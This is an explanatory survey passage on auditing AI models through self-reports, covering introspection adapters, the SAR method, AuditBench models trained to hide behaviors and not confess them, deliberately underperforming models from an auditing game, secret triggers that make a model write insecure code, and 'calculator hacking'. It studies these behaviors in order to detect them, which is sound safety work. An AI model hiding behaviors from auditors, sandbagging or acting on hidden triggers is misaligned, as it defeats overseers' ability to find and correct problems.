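Some self-reports could reveal problems that a tester wouldn't think to ask about. In *Introspection Adapters*, researchers give known behaviors, such as adding errors when a user asks for spelling corrections, to hundreds of copies of one model. They train a single adapter to make every copy describe its own behavior, then train it further to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones. They can then attach the adapter to a copy whose behavior they don't know.

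AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to confess them. On this set, an AI investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The investigator made ten guesses per model and needed only one to be right. The adapter described the hidden behavior correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

It also produced many false reports. When the researchers attached it to the original model, many of the behaviors it reported came from its training examples, and the model didn't have them. For two deliberately underperforming models from the UK AISI auditing game, it reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behavior. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

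Kutsyk and Zieliński's method, SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), builds a separate adapter for each model from that model and its fine-tuning data. They first subtract the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts, which gives a pattern associated with the learned behavior. They then train the adapter to keep this pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another part of the training keeps the model describing the behavior instead of performing it. Without that part, a model trained to switch to French might answer in French.

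SAR was tested on seven models, each with an implanted behavior, and a control model with nothing hidden. Each model answered 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behavior. SAR's average hit rate across the eight models was 66%, compared with 39% for Introspection Adapters. It also reduced the share of answers that described a wrong behavior from 59% to 29%.

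The hit rate makes both methods look more precise than a single answer would be. If each answer independently has a one-in-five chance of being right, at least one of five will be right 67% of the time. An investigator who doesn't know the behavior in advance has to test every report, true or false. SAR's coverage is still valuable because the results for Introspection Adapters were so erratic. The older adapter had a hit rate of 100% for a model that inserted French phrases and 0% for one that switched entirely to French, while SAR detected both behaviors.

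Both kinds of adapter report what a model does, but not how often. The report "I give harmful advice" could describe a model that does so in half its responses or in one out of 10,000. How often the adapter mentions a behavior doesn't measure how often the behavior occurs, either. A report is more useful for suggesting what to count, and a tester can then measure the rate by running the model.

These methods matter most for behavior that depends on a rare trigger. Suppose a secret string makes a model write insecure code, and the string appears in one prompt in a million. A test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. If the model otherwise writes safe code, its overall rate of insecure code is at most one in a million, so a self-forecast of zero is almost perfectly calibrated. But anyone who knows the string can make the model write insecure code whenever they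 like.

Ordinary questions don't uncover this behavior, because they don't contain the trigger. A model that answers by simulating itself would simulate its response to a normal prompt. Asking how it would respond to a triggered prompt would work better, but the tester would already have to know the trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński think that models answer general questions with the standard assistant descriptions they learned in training. SAR tries to avoid this problem by activating the pattern without the trigger.

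SAR's reports also seem to reflect what the model has learned, not just what the fine-tuning data contains. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied SAR at five stages of training a French-switching model, the hit rate was at most 8% while the model responded weakly or not at all to the trigger, and rose above 50% once the trigger worked reliably. But SAR requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside tester usually won't have.

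### Asking the model or asking about models

The main argument for using self-forecasts alongside other evidence is that asking a question takes only seconds. Developers can also check the answers against measured rates where those exist. The forecasts based on exact questions contained a little information that other models' behavior didn't, with a partial correlation of 0.12. A forecast about one model should help most when models differ, and they differed most on the airline-policy test. There, the first-person question had a correlation of 0.11, compared with −0.09 for both the generic-agent question and the other models' measured rates.

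That example is weaker than it looks, because the test had only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves predicted the target better still, at 0.24. The partial correlation also adds very little in practice. If other models' measured rates correlate with a model's behavior at 0.53, and the self-forecast has a partial correlation of 0.12, the best combination of the two has a correlation R given by

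R² = 0.53² + (1 − 0.53²) × 0.12²

This makes R about 0.54. In the example with 200 test runs, the improvement would produce less than one additional incident. Blandfort and Pawar trained a combined forecast, and on each test it did only about as well as the better of its two parts.

The generic-agent question takes no more effort to ask than the first-person one, and its answers predicted behavior at least as well and understated harm less. Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend using either this question or the measured behavior of a similar model when direct testing is impossible. OpenAI's results somewhat support relying on a similar model, since the previous model's rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as an elaborate simulation did.

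But a similar model's behavior can't reveal a new problem. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so the previous model's rates would have given no sign of it. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation would have revealed it before release, but they didn't compare their method with the model's own forecasts, so it isn't known whether GPT-5.1 would have predicted the behavior. Nor can a similar model's behavior reveal a secret trigger, because neither similar models nor AI agents in general share that trigger.

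The case for asking a model about itself is therefore strongest when the model is unusual, but models without special training have been least able to forecast their own behavior in those cases. For now, a tester who can ask only one question would do better to ask the generic one. Special training could change this, as the results with reporting adapters suggest, but a developer would first have to show that the trained model's forecasts are more accurate than answers to the generic question on measurable behavior.

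### Scoring developers' predictions

Regulators could use forecasts, whether made by people or by models, to judge how well a developer understands its model. In the GovAI proposal described earlier, a developer predicts the results of tests it can't run. Chan suggests that a regulator could respond to poor predictions by requiring more tests or closer monitoring, or by blocking the release until the predictions improve.

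The score needs a fair baseline. In Chan's example, a developer's yes-or-no predictions are right about half the time, which suggests a poor understanding of the model. But someone who always predicts the more common result could be right much more often without understanding the model at all. Chan also proposes a better baseline, a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size. The generic-agent question could play a similar role for a model's self-forecasts. The number of tests also matters, since someone who guesses at random on 100 evenly balanced tests will get 60 or more right about 3% of the time.

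Underestimating a dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator might want to penalize underestimates more heavily. Chan notes that this would encourage developers to exaggerate. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the error, and three times as large for an underestimate as for an equal overestimate. A developer then minimizes its expected penalty by reporting a number that it thinks has a 75% chance of being too high. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind the predictions, or penalizing developers who consistently overestimate.

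It's also possible that nobody predicts well, and then the scores would do little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Chan therefore recommends that developers start by running such exercises internally. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4 came close to this. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates and published the results, including the forecasts' failure to beat the previous model's rates as a predictor. However, OpenAI chose the categories and measured the outcomes itself, and it made the forecasts by running the model, which Chan's proposal would forbid.
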